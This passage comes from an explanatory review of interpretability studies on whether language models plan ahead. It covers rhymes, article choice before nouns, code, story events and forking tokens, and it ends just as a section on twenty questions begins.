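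Jacopin's follow-up explains much of the effect. Randomly chosen features also raised the probability of their own words most at the last token, though to much lower levels. A push towards a word has the most direct route to the output at that token. The features that the experiment suppressed weren't active there, so setting them to negative values pushed the model away from certain words rather than removing an existing plan.

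The follow-up also tried the method that had worked in Haiku, steering at the line break. The prompt ended after the third line, and the models wrote the whole fourth line. In Gemma 2 2B, the injected word "around" became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, and never without steering. The line's ending hardly changed. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", still rhymes with "about". Across all the models and transcoders in this test, the injected word appeared in 1,545 lines and came first in 1,540 of them.

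The choice of features may partly explain the difference in results. Lindsey and colleagues took their "green" feature from a poem in which it was already active as a planned ending. Jacopin had no tools to trace such features in the small models, and instead picked features by the words they make a model more likely to say. A feature for saying "around" next may differ from one for ending the line with "around". A search through every feature active at the line breaks found no concentration of features for the coming rhyme, but it would have missed a plan whose features don't directly promote rhyming words.

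The patching experiment on Gemma 2 2B avoids this problem because it uses no features, and its result makes a hidden rhyme plan at the line break much less likely. The model could still have planned the rhyme at the last word of the third line, which the patch left unchanged. Jacopin could not repeat the experiment in Llama 3.2 1B because that model rhymed in at most 8% of lines on the prompts the test required.

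### Why some steering failed

Jacopin's earlier paper reports that six other methods failed to redirect the rhyme in Gemma 2 2B, including steering with average differences between rhyme groups. Maar and colleagues used the same kind of vector successfully in all 23 of their models, including Gemma 2 2B. Three differences between the experiments probably explain the conflicting results.

The failed methods intervened at the last token of the prompt, just before the rhyme, whereas Maar and colleagues intervened at the end of the first line. By the last token, a model may already have retrieved the original rhyme, and it has only the remaining layers to replace it. A change to the cue takes effect before the model retrieves a rhyme.

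The two studies also measured success differently. Jacopin counted a success only if a specific target word became the model's most likely next word. Raising that word's probability from almost nothing to 40% would count as a failure if another word was still more likely. Maar and colleagues let the model compose the line freely and counted any final word with the right sound. A vector averaged over many "-ain" lines should not favour "rain" over "pain" or "vain", so it could succeed by Maar and colleagues' measure but fail by Jacopin's.

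Finally, the failed methods added a new direction without suppressing the features for the old rhyme. Jacopin blames the failures on both this and the strict measure. Jacopin now applies the claim that such methods can't reveal planning only to the six versions in the paper.

Jacopin later ran a modified version of the steering experiment by Maar and colleagues, and in Llama 3.2 3B the rate of the old rhyme fell from 60% to 30%. Jacopin added the vector about 80% of the way through the network, while Maar and colleagues chose the best layer for each model, usually an early one when steering at the last word. They also measured how often the new rhyme appeared, which can't be inferred from a drop in the old one.

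In the rerun, the steering vector was 4.0 units long in Llama 3.2 1B and 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B, so the same multiplier may disturb one model far more than the other. Some of the difference in length may only reflect the general size of each model's activations. Still, small differences in steering success may not mean that the models differ in planning ability.

Transcoders can mislead in a similar way. In Qwen3 0.6B, injecting one feature raised the target word's probability 3.5-fold, while injecting a different one raised it nearly 34,000-fold. Even then, the probability was only 0.009, too low to change much of the text. A failure with one transcoder and one feature is therefore weak evidence about the model.

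### Planning a sound or planning a word

Most of the successful experiments on open models changed a rhyme sound, whereas the experiments on Haiku changed particular words. This matters for backward planning because a sound restricts the words before it much less than a particular word does. "Like a starving" fits before "rabbit" and "a powerful" fits before "habit", but no single phrase fits before every word that rhymes with "grab it". A model that has planned only a sound can write most of the line without using that plan, as long as the line can still end with that sound.

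Such a goal can be unspecific in Qwen3. Hanna and Ameisen found that these models usually combine a feature for the vowel with another for the final consonant, rather than using one feature for a rhyme like "-ayed". These features respond to pieces of words in various spellings, and they constrain how the last word sounds but not what it means.

Maar and colleagues tried to steer towards a particular word in the two models where steering at the line break worked. After the first line "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight", they steered towards an ending in either "light" or "night". Both rhyme with "tight", so a vector that carried only the sound could not favour one over the other. The steering changed the chance of the chosen word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. Both effects were smaller than those of steering between rhyme families.

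The researchers suspect that planning for specific words emerges as models grow. The difference between the two models fits this, but Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 differ in more than size. The vectors also came from a handful of lines, because they kept only first lines that led to the intended word at least 80% of the time. A vector from so few lines could easily reflect their topic too. For example, a line about darkness might favour "night" even if the model represented no ending.

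Gemma 3 27B is therefore the best candidate among these models for the kind of planning found in Haiku. It stores the rhyme at the line break, can use what it stores there, and responds to some extent when one word is swapped for another with the same rhyme. Maar and colleagues report only how often the line ended in each word, so it is still unknown whether changing "light" to "night" at the line break also changes the words before the rhyme in open models.

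## Do models plan in ordinary prose, answers and code?

Even sentences that don't rhyme contain words whose form depends on what follows them. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", for example, the article is "an" because the next word is "accountant". This is about the smallest possible case of backward planning, and it is easier to test than a line of verse because only one article is correct.

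### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen collected 458 descriptions of professions and everyday objects. The noun described takes "a" in 353 of them and "an" in the other 105. Each prompt began with a completed example, such as "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist", so that the model would answer in the same form.

All the Qwen3 models tested, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. The two smallest always wrote "a", so they got every "an" case wrong. Accuracy on "an" rose steadily through the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models and passed 80% at 14 billion.

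Qwen3 14B arrives at "an" in three main steps, all while it processes the word "is":

1. The description activates features for accountants and accounting.
2. These activate features that promote words beginning with "acc".
3. The features for the planned word activate others that promote an article, and "an" becomes the most likely next token.

The "accountant" features seem to be ordinary features for the word, like the "rabbit" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

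To check that a model uses its features for the planned noun when choosing an article, Hanna and Ameisen found these features in every example. They set them to zero where the model had chosen the right article and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one. Removing the features made "an" less likely, and boosting them made it much more likely. Boosting randomly chosen features didn't help.

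Neither change had much effect on nouns that take "a". This makes sense if the model writes "a" by default, because it then needs to anticipate only the nouns that begin with a vowel sound.

Boosting also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which often got "an" wrong. Far fewer features for the noun were active when these models got it wrong than when they got it right. They seem to have the connection from noun to article, but often don't activate the noun's features strongly enough to use it.

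The "accountant" feature might also raise the score of "an" directly, without an intermediate step from noun to article, because the two words have similar vectors in the model's output matrix. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by repeating the changes with all other features frozen, so that only the direct effect remained. Removing the noun features then did much less harm, and boosting them hurt as often as it helped. Most of the effect must therefore pass through later features, such as the ones that promote an article.

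### Is "an accountant" just a stock phrase?

A model could also treat "an accountant" as a single unit, as it might treat "New York". It would then write "an" as the start of a familiar phrase, without choosing the article to suit the noun. Hanna and Ameisen reply that models behave similarly with "there is 1 dog left", which is much less likely to be a stored phrase.

Made-up words give a stronger answer, because no model can have memorised a phrase that contains one. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, 2026) used them to test three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. A model represents each token as a vector called an embedding. Kim and Lee trained a classifier on the embeddings of words whose spelling matches their first sound, such as "apple" and "banana". It correctly classified 129 of 132 exceptions, such as "hour"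 and "university", so the embeddings must contain information about sound as well as spelling. Nearly all the information the classifier used lay along a single direction, d.

They next created 500 artificial embeddings that resembled those of real words. For each one, they removed the part along d to get z₀ and then added back a chosen amount:

z(α) = z₀ + αd

They placed the artificial word in a Chinese sentence that meant "I saw a …" and asked for an English translation. As α rose from a value typical of consonants to one typical of vowels, all three models switched from preferring "a" to preferring "an". The models therefore follow a general rule about sounds.

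In that experiment the noun was already in the prompt, so the model didn't have to anticipate it. Kim and Lee tested anticipation on Wikipedia text with a version of the Future Lens method. They used the activations just before the article ("a" or "an") to guess which noun the model would favour after writing it. In late layers, the actual noun was among the top five guesses about 90% of the time, far more often than for randomly chosen places in the text. Changing the part of the activations that corresponded to the noun's first sound flipped the article in 84–90% of cases at the best layers.

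Both figures come from favourable conditions, because Kim and Lee kept only passages where the model correctly predicted both the article and the noun. Late layers also contain the model's choice of the next token, the article, and "an" implies a vowel sound, so the direction Kim and Lee changed may partly represent the article rather than the noun. The test with frozen features in Qwen3 is better evidence on this point because it starts from features for a particular noun.

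### Numbers, Spanish nouns and Chinese measure words

In Hanna and Ameisen's second task, the model must choose a verb that agrees with a number. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", it should write "is", because the answer is 1. All the models did well when the correct verb was "are". When it was "is", the two smallest failed, the 4-billion-parameter model was right slightly less than half the time, and the models with 8 billion or more parameters were always right. Removing and boosting the features for the number had much the same effect as in the article task.

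Arithmetic wasn't the obstacle for the small models, which still wrote the right number even after the wrong verb, as in "there are 1 dog". Qwen3 14B and 32B did worse on this test. Given "is", they tended to write "1" even when the answer was larger, so they seem to give more weight to agreement. In the article task, models given the wrong article still wrote the intended noun in up to 30–40% of cases.

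The results were weaker in Spanish. The prompt "El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es" (the sea animal with eight tentacles is) should be followed by "el", because the noun "pulpo" (octopus) is masculine. Accuracy on the feminine article "la" improved with model size but never exceeded 60%, and changing the features for the noun had little effect. Few of these features were active, and some of them represented the English word, which has no grammatical gender. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that the Qwen3 models aren't very good at Spanish.

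They had more success in Chinese, which requires a measure word between a number and a noun, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". In ten sentences, they suppressed the features for the expected noun and boosted those for the noun from another sentence. In the best-performing model, the measure word changed to suit the new noun about 52% of the time. When they froze later features, the effect was roughly half as large. A direct link therefore explains more in Chinese than in English, perhaps because some Chinese measure words are close in meaning to their nouns.

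### Planning the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues tested the articles "a" and "an" in a question-answering task, using the same 23 models as in their rhyme experiments. They chose ten pairs of nouns that take different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale". They made each steering vector from 13 questions per noun, using the same averaging method as for rhymes, and added it at a single token near the end of a new question. The question's last word usually worked best, though in some Llama and Qwen models the question mark did.

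In every model, steering changed the article as well as the noun. For example, steering from "elephant" to "whale" made "a" more common and "an" less common. The noun was harder to control. When the question strongly suggested one noun, steering produced the other noun much less often than a direct question about that other noun would have. Steering worked better on neutral questions, such as "What large mammal is endangered?" Maar and colleagues think the model spreads its planned answer over several positions and layers, so changing one of them isn't enough.

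The article comes before the noun, so the model must have worked out something about the noun by then. It is less clear that the model had chosen the noun by the end of the question. Questions about whales and elephants differ in subject matter, so a vector made from them may represent ideas such as the sea. Adding the vector could change how the model interprets the question, and the model might work out the answer only when it needs an article.

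Another experiment on Gemma 3 27B avoids some of this difficulty. One question was "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", and the answer began "Now there". Steering the model from 3 towards 1 at the question mark made it write "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. When the researchers instead added "is" to the prompt, the model never wrote "1". So the wrong verb alone can't explain the wrong number, and the steering must have changed something about the answer itself.

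That question was unusually easy to steer. Across all the test questions whose answer was 3, steering produced "is" only about 9% of the time, and "1" also about 9% of the time. Steering in the other direction, from 1 towards 3, changed the verb to "are" in 53% of cases but never changed the number to 3, so it seems to have changed the grammar without changing the planned answer.

### Planning and improvisation in code

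Writing code involves goals further ahead than the next noun. Nainani and colleagues looked for planning features in Gemma 2 2B as it solved MBPP problems, which are short Python exercises with tests. They define a planning feature as one that promotes a token the model writes later (future-token encoding) and whose subtraction both changes the tokens leading up to that token and removes the token (precursor influence).

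Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, and the researchers used about 16,000 features per layer. Testing every feature at every position of a 100-token prompt would take more than 40 million runs, so they built a partly automated pipeline to narrow the search:

1. Take one token that the model is about to write, and find a small set of features that can mostly reproduce this prediction without the others. This typically leaves 20,000 to 30,000 combinations of feature and position.
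2. Keep the features that promote a token from later in the output. Group those that promote the same token from the same layer and position.
3. Subtract a whole group at once and let the model continue. Label the group as planning if the result meets the second criterion and isn't nonsense.
4. Work back through the positions to find where the group first has this effect.
5. Test the remaining features just before the later token is due, and label those that matter only there as improvisation.

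The pipeline found no planning when Gemma 2 2B completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Some features responded to sounds like the end of "habit" and others to compulsion, as in "had to grab". The features that promoted "habit" had an effect only at the last token. The line also reads like improvisation, since "crunchy" is a natural word for a carrot but an odd one for a habit.

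Nainani and colleagues ran their pipeline on 60 coding exercises that the instruction-tuned model could solve. The pipeline labelled 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave the other 36 neither label. They found no clear rule for when the model switches between planning and improvisation, even on similar exercises or from one token to the next.

In the most convincing example, the model had to write a program that forms the largest possible number from a list of digits. Its program began with "digits.sort()". Just before it wrote "digits", a feature in layer 17 was promoting "sort". When the researchers suppressed "sort", the model instead wrote a loop that finds the largest single digit, which fails the tests. The model therefore seems to have chosen "digits" as its first word because it planned to sort them.

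Another exercise was to sort pairs by their second element. Python counts from zero, so the correct program needs the number 1, as in "sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])". A feature at "sorted" promoted the later "1". When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket straight after "marks", leaving out the instruction to use the second element. The feature could be a plan for "1", but the prompt specifies the second value, so the researchers may also have suppressed the model's representation of the request.

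The researchers' example of a formula for tetrahedral numbers is doubtful. The model wrote n(n+1)(n+2)/6, and the pipeline traced a plan for the "2" back to the word "find" in "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number". At "find", the model hasn't yet read "tetrahedral", so it can't be planning this particular formula. The paper's appendix also lists the suppressed token as "1" rather than "2". Since "1" was already in the prompt, their own rules would make this a "can't say" case.

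The second criterion is also easier to meet in code than it sounds. If a change makes the model start with a different token, the model may write a different program, and the later token can disappear for that reason alone. A stricter test would hold the next few tokens fixed and check whether the later token still becomes less likely, as Lindsey and colleagues did with "like a starving".

### What instruction tuning changes

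Nainani and colleagues also ran the base version of Gemma 2 2B on the 24 labelled exercises. It solved all 11 that the tuned model had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 that the tuned model had planned. If the six failures were spread at random over the 24 exercises, all six would be among the 13 planned ones only about 1% of the time. But the planned exercises may be harder, and the tuned model solved all 24 because the researchers had kept only exercises it could solve.

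The base model's mistakes suggest that it plans too, sometimes towards the wrong token. On tetrahedral numbers, it had features for both the correct "2" and a minus sign, and it wrote the wrong formula, 1+2(n−1). Suppressing the minus-sign feature led it to write the correct formula. On the largest-number exercise, it planned towards "max" and never sorted the digits. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves a model's choice of goal rather than creating the ability to plan.

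Hanna and Ameisen's comparison of base and instruction-tuned Qwen3 models supports the view that tuning doesn't create planning. The base models were slightly better at choosing "an" but much worse at choosing "is". Hanna and Ameisen think this difference comes from the training data, since the article task resembles ordinary text, while instruction tuning includes a lot of mathematics.

### Steering a story towards a word

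An article or a verb needs only one word of preparation. To look for slightly longer planning in prose, Hanna and Ameisen steered children's stories towards words such as "night" by multiplying the features for the word by three, five or seven. This rarely produced a context that suited the word. In one success, "She saw a cat and started to follow it" became "She saw a cat in the night", where the added words "in the" prepare for "night".

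In one failure, a model steered towards "day" wrote "there was a day when all the day of day day day". The larger models' text was no more coherent than the smaller models'. The experiment shows that a model can sometimes prepare a short phrase for a word, but not that it often does so on its own, because the researchers supplied the goal words.

### Do models know what will happen next in a story?

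A model might plan the events of a story without planning its exact words. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, tested this on four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters: OLMo 3.1, Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and Mistral Small 3.2. Each model wrote 500 stories from the prompt "Write a long story". GPT-6 Sol, a more capable proprietary model, then marked 23,355 important events in the stories and labelled each as changing one or more of a character's thoughts or feelings, a relationship, and the outside world.

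Jung and colleagues trained probes on the models' activations at the end of each event in a story to predict the types of later events. In all four models, the probes predicted the types of at least the next four events better than guesses based on how common each type was. A probe may only be picking up clues from the story so far, so they also trained other classifiers on numerical summaries that a separate model produced from the same text.

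The probes clearly outperformed these classifiers only for the next event. They scored 0.64 to 0.75 for that event, beating the better text-based classifier by 0.04 to 0.09. Guessing from frequencies scored 0.43 to 0.47. For later events, there was no reliable sign that the activations revealed more than the text did. The models could still have planned further ahead, but this method gives no good evidence that they did.

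Jung and colleagues also used a probe to steer OLMo 3.1 32B towards or away from events that change relationships. At one steering strength, the share of such events rose by 17 percentage points in one direction and fell by 24 in the other. The same approach failed in Gemma 4 31B, although the probe's predictions there were just as good. In OLMo, the researchers added the steering vector at every token, including while the model wrote the events. Steering could therefore have changed each event as the model wrote it, without changing any earlier plan. The researchers don't claim to have found a planning process.

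### Why models may learn to plan piece by piece

In the Qwen3 family, planning improves with model size, but faster on some tasks than others. The 8-billion-parameter model always chose "is" correctly but often missed "an", and even the 14-billion-parameter model rarely prepared more than a short phrase for a rhyme. Forward planning also improves before backward planning, so a model can often represent a coming word before it can adapt the words that lead up to it.

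Hanna and Ameisen explain this by what a model must learn for backward planning. A feature for "accountant" helps with the article only if the model has also learned how a noun's sound determines that article. Verbs, measure words and rhymes each need a different connection. Because the model has limited capacity, they expect it to learn the connections that reduce its training loss the most. Articles are far more common than couplets in English text. On this view, a model acquires many separate planning skills rather than one general ability.

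Maar and colleagues' work gives some support to this account. The attention heads that carry information about a rhyme contribute little when a model answers a question, where a different head matters. But both groups' circuits have a similar overall pattern, in which features for a goal activate others that adapt the text to it. A model could reuse the first part of that pattern across tasks and still have to learn the second part for each task.

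The size at which a skill appears also depends on the model and the test. Kim and Lee found article planning in models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, while Qwen3 1.7B never wrote "an" in Hanna and Ameisen's test. The models come from different families, and Kim and Lee examined only cases where the model succeeded. A small model may therefore plan an article in easy, familiar text but default to "a" when the noun is harder to guess.

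These studies cover models well behind the best current ones. The most detailed results on articles come from Qwen3 14B, which Alibaba released in 2025, and those on code come from Gemma 2 2B, released in 2024. The models in the story study are newer but have at most 32 billion parameters. Ma and Rui tested models with up to 70 billion, but on rhymes rather than articles or code. If planning keeps improving with size, the leading models probably plan more than any of these. Outside researchers can't easily check this, because the companies don't release those models' weights, and open transcoders are scarce even for large open models.

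## Is a plan fixed once it is made?

What a language model stores at the line break is fixed, but it does not necessarily settle how the line will end, even though a forward pass is deterministic. Attention carries information only from earlier positions to later ones, so nothing the model writes in the second line can alter its activations at the line break. If Claude 3.5 Haiku has stored "rabbit" and "habit" there, both remain in the cache until the end of the poem.

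The ending can still change. Every later forward pass uses the stored activations and the words written since, and software picks those words partly at random. A new word can make later positions rely more on one stored goal or shift towards another.

### How a sampled word changes the likely ending

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, gives the size of the change:

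P(goal | text, new word) ∝ P(goal | text) × P(new word | text, goal)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". You work out the right-hand side for each possible goal, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1.

In the earlier example with made-up numbers, "rabbit" starts at 0.6 and "habit" at 0.4. "Like" comes next in half of the "rabbit" lines and has an overall probability of 0.34, so

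P("rabbit" | "like") = 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.34 = 0.88

P("rabbit" | some other word) = 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.66 = 0.45

If the software draws "like", "rabbit" becomes much more likely; otherwise, "habit" becomes the most likely ending. Weighted by how often each happens, the two results average out at the original 0.6, so you can't predict which way the next word will shift the probabilities. But they do tend to move towards certainty, since one of them has to be 1 by the end of the line.

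This equation, like the earlier one for mixtures of endings, holds for any program that writes lines with these probabilities, even one that represents no ending. To show that a word revises a goal, we need a case where the model represented the goal before it wrote the word.

The choice between "a" and "an" can test whether a plan is fixed, because Qwen3 models use features for the coming noun to choose the article. When Hanna and Ameisen forced the wrong article, even the best models wrote the expected noun in only 30–40% of cases, compared with over 80% for the larger models after the right article. The models sometimes kept the expected noun even though it was ungrammatical, but more often they dropped it. This shows that a written word can override a plan, but not how often that happens in ordinary writing, where a model that is good at articles would rarely choose the wrong one.

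### Finding the word that decides the answer

Researchers can find the decisive words in a response by going back and writing it again from each point. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, did this with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now long out of date:

1. Have the model write a response, taking the most likely token each time.
2. Return to each position and list every token that had a probability of at least 5% there.
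3. From each of these tokens, let the model write 30 new continuations, and record their final answers.
4. Combine the answers, weighted by probability, into a forecast of the final answer as it stood at that position.

A token is a forking token if choosing a different one leads to a very different forecast. The method needs a lot of compute, about a million tokens for each response.

The correct answer to one question was the actress Robin Tunney, and she was the most likely final answer for the first 33 tokens of GPT-3.5's response. The model then had to name the American actress born on June 19, 1972, and wrote "Mia", the first name of Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. From that token on, Mia Sara was almost certain to be the final answer. The response then credited her with a film she wasn't in. The most likely answer had a probability of about 40% at the start of the response and nearly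 100% at the end, so the model's final confidence did not show how uncertain the outcome had been.

Forks can occur at tokens that seem unrelated to the answer, not only at obvious places such as names. In a maths problem about electricity use, the most likely answer was either $3,528 or $504, depending on whether the model opened a bracket after "weekly consumption". Both were wrong, although the correct answer, 21, had been the most likely at the start.

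Bigelow and colleagues checked 30 responses in each of seven tasks for abrupt changes in the forecast. They found at least one such change in 63% of responses to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, 43% for exam questions from many subjects, and 27% for school maths problems. They also found at least one in 7% of short stories where the model had to reach one of two given endings, but none in responses to a simple puzzle about coin flips.

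They suggest that language models differ from people in this way. Someone who says "hole" by mistake for "hotel" won't usually change the story to fit, but a language model might, because it decides what to say as it goes. The experiment can't establish that the model decides as it goes, since it measures only the text. A model that had represented both actresses in advance would fork at the same token as one that had represented neither. Forking tokens do show that one word could overturn any plan the model had.

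Later work also suggests that GPT-3.5's forecasts looked more erratic than they were. With 30 continuations, an estimate of a 50% probability is typically off by about 9 percentage points, which makes a steady forecast look jumpy. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) sampled 200 continuations per token from Llama 3 8B on 100 multiple-choice questions, and up to 1,000 on a few of them. The forecasts became smooth except at a small number of forks, which means that most words in a response hardly affect the answer. Disagreement between repeated measurements shrank almost exactly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of continuations, as expected from sampling error. Resampling a reasoning model of the same size sentence by sentence gave much the same results.

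*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) reports an example from a larger reasoning model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, with 16 continuations from each of 128 line breaks in the model's solution to a competition maths problem. The estimated chance of a correct answer changed by at least 25 percentage points at eight places, and later in the solution it reached 100% and stayed there. Some of the eight changes could be sampling error, because two estimates from 16 continuations can easily differ by 18 points when the true chance is the same. Sampling error is less likely to explain the later stretch, where every continuation from every line break was correct.

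Six of the ten places where the model's own words were least predictable came after the answer had settled. The software was still making random choices there, but they affected only how the model expressed the solution, not the answer itself.

### Settling on an answer before writing it

One way to test whether a model has settled on an answer is to stop it halfway, let it continue, and see if it gives the same answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, point out that this test can't tell us this if the software always picks the most likely token. The model will then reproduce the rest of its response exactly, wherever it is restarted, so its answer would look fixed from the first word even if the model hadn't planned it.

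They instead measured how strongly the model favoured each answer at every token. For a yes-or-no question, the measure is

δ = log P(yes | text so far) − log P(no | text so far)

where P is the probability that the model would state that answer if it had to do so next. A δ of 2 means that "yes" has about 88% of the probability and "no" the rest. They dated the model's commitment to the first token at which it favoured its eventual answer at least this strongly and after which it never switched.

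Qwen3 4B answered questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, using five lines that ended with a verdict. In the main experiments, the verdict came after roughly 37 to 54 tokens, and the model settled on it an average of 17 to 31 tokens before stating it. Eight wrong verdicts followed the same pattern, with an average lead of about 19 tokens, so the measure tracks the verdict the model will give, whether or not it is correct.

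This is good evidence that an answer can be settled before it appears, but not that early preferences are permanent, because the definition excludes any preference that later flipped. The lines before the verdict may also have revealed the answer, for example by stating the sum, in which case the model was reading off a result and needed no plan. Zhang and colleagues could shift δ by steering the model's activations, but they could not reliably change the verdict.

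Words a model has already written can make it hard to steer. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, studied a problem that asks for the profit or loss on a book sold for 25.75, given that selling it for 27.50 would make a 10% profit. The book cost 25, so the answer is a 3% profit. Llama 3.2 3B worked out the cost correctly, then wrote that it would "calculate the loss". The word "loss", token 114, sharply shifted the forecast of the model's final answer from a 3% profit to a 3% loss.

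The researchers made a steering vector from the difference between responses that reached the correct answer and responses that didn't. They added it from a chosen token onwards. Steering worked fairly well if it began before "loss" but almost never worked if it began afterwards. Across this response's tokens, steering tended to work better where the correct answer was still reasonably likely, with a correlation of 0.57.

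Zur and colleagues take this to mean that a model is easiest to steer before it has committed to an answer. In this example, the commitment seems to be at least partly in the text. Steering that begins after "loss" leaves the activations at that word unchanged, and every later position can attend to them.

### How far ahead, and how many alternatives?

A model could adapt to an unexpected word more easily if it had already prepared for more than one continuation. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues looked for such alternatives in small transformers, as well as measuring how far ahead the models prepared. They used an auxiliary network to compress large sets of activations into a limited number of codes, then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together. From these counts they calculated the mutual information between two sets of activations, A and B:

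I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

where the sum runs over all pairs of codes. This is zero if the code for A tells you nothing about the code for B, and it grows as one becomes a better guide to the other. If each has two equally common codes that always match, for instance, the mutual information is one bit. The values depend on how the auxiliary network assigns its codes, so only comparisons within an experiment are meaningful.

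Their earlier results used this measure. In an artificial grammar, activations on the prompt were mostly informative about the next few tokens, but when the model had to find a path through a graph, they were also informative about later steps. How far a model looks ahead therefore depends on the task. When it has prepared only a few tokens, there is little plan for a sampled word to change, and each new word helps decide what comes next.

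In the test for alternatives, every graph contained two correct paths and a decoy, with no intermediate nodes in common. For cases where the model wrote one correct path, the researchers measured how much its activations on the prompt revealed about the other correct path, relative to the decoy. In models with ordinary next-token training, this ratio was 7.6 for paths of four nodes and 1.45 for paths of six. With multi-token training, it was 6.3 and 1.8.

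The models thus kept some information about a correct answer they didn't give, though much less on the harder task. Both correct paths end at the goal, so a model that works back from the goal would find both, and the information could be left over from that search rather than kept as a backup. Mutual information also can't show whether the model would switch to the other path if a sampled token led toward it. Sion's probes, by contrast, could barely identify the path a model hadn't chosen, but that experiment used different models and symbolic worlds.

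Zur and colleagues found signs that a model represents alternative answers while it writes out its reasoning. They trained linear probes to predict the distribution of final answers that Llama 3.2 3B might reach from a given token. Probes on Llama's own activations had an error of 0.11, where zero is perfect. As a control, they trained probes on Gemma 2 2B's activations for the same text, and these had an error of 0.19. Always assigning all the probability to the most common answer gave an error of 0.85.

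Most of the information about where the reasoning might lead was therefore available to any model that read the text. Llama's activations seemed to add some information about its own possible answers. The study covered only ten problems, and Gemma 2 2B's smaller size may explain part of the gap.

### False first steps

Some researchers think that a model's plans are least reliable at the beginning of a response. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, explain this with another version of Bayes' rule:

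P(response | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | response) × P(response)

The last factor, the prior, is how common a response is for that kind of task. The factor before it, the likelihood, is how well the response accounts for this particular prompt. A person's prompt differs slightly from text the model would write itself. On their account, this makes the model less certain which responses fit, so the prior has more influence and the first plan is closer to a typical response. As the model adds its own words, the context becomes more familiar and leaves fewer responses that fit. The plan shifts towards what the prompt asked for and then stabilises. An early plan would therefore be a poor guide to later words, even in a model that always follows its current plan.

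The researchers tested two predictions of this account on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The first was that planning strengthens during a response. Each model wrote 69 sequences of 60 guesses at the heights of random British adults, and the researchers used its activations at each comma to predict the third guess ahead. The share of variation in those guesses that the activations explained rose as the sequences went on, to nearly 80% for Llama and close to 100% for Qwen.

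Repetition could explain this result more simply than a plan becoming firmer. The software always took the most likely token, and models often fall into repeating patterns at that setting. Once a sequence repeats, its next few numbers are easy to predict from the text without a plan. Hanna and Ameisen made the same objection about a model that counts in twos.

The experiment also lacked a comparison with human-written sequences of the same length. Any relevant text narrows down what can follow, as "like" does for "rabbit", so predictions should usually improve as a response grows, whoever wrote the earlier part.

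The second experiment did compare the two kinds of text. The researchers gave each model 64 random integers from a bell curve and asked it to continue with 64 more. They then gave it only its own 64 numbers and asked it to continue again. If a model plans better from its own text, its first new number should be closer to the centre of the curve, on average, the second time.

This happened for Llama in some cases. When the true average was 10, its first number averaged −1.9 after the real samples and 9.4 after its own. Across seven such averages, its first number was significantly closer to the true average after its own samples in three cases and significantly further away in two. For Qwen, none of the seven differences was statistically significant.

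The results give stronger evidence that a model can recover from a false first step. Both models often began with numbers that were too low, then moved towards the right average within the same sequence. But they could have done so by adjusting each number to the ones before it. Yan and colleagues also note that they haven't tested ordinary prose.

### Can a small model correct itself?

All this seems to contradict Jacopin's claim that small models commit to an answer early and never correct it. In one test, Jacopin steered Gemma 2 2B towards "around" from layer 22 onwards, at the last token before the rhyme, then tried to reverse this by adding a feature for "back" in layers 23 to 25, at up to twice the strength. The probability of "around" rose from 0.46 to 0.51, while that of "back" stayed below 0.00002.

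The test takes place within one forward pass, before the model writes another word, so "never corrects" means that the last few layers don't reverse what earlier ones favoured. Forking tokens change what happens from one forward pass to the next. A model's layers 22 to 25 could be unable to reverse an answer favoured earlier in the pass, and the model could still give a different answer once the software has added an unexpected word to the text.

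The evidence that a plan can't be reversed within a forward pass is also fairly weak. Jacopin kept steering towards "around" in the same layers as the attempted correction, so the correction towards "back" had to counteract that steering as well as the earlier choice of "around". Jacopin also reports that an attention head in layer 21 didn't respond to the correction, but it couldn't have, because layer 21 runs before the correction starts in layer 23.

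In a second test, on facts, Jacopin replaced Llama 3.2 1B's activations at the subject of a sentence with those for a different subject. This changed 22.5% of predictions when done in the first four layers and none in the last four. By the last four layers, the model has probably already copied what it needs from the subject to the end of the sentence, so changing the activations at the subject would have no effect even if the answer could still change.

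These small models are poorly suited to studying whether a plan gets revised. Jacopin later found that steering the rhyme worked only right next to the rhyming word, which leaves no words in between to disturb the plan. A better test would use a model that prepares its rhyme a line ahead, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers could let it store "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, insert the words "a powerful", and track both sets of features through the rest of the line. If the "rabbit" features stayed dominant and the line still ended in "rabbit", the plan would have survived the interruption. If the "habit" features took over at the later positions, the model would have revised its goal, even though its activations at the line break had not changed.

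## Does a model ever settle a choice only when asked for it?

When Claude 3.5 Haiku starts the second line of the carrot couplet, its activations already contain possible endings. A model starting a game of twenty questions may have no candidate objects in its activations, even though it says it has thought of one. It answers a series of yes-or-no questions and then names an object that fits every answer, but it may have settled on that object only when the user asked for it.

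### Asking for the object twice

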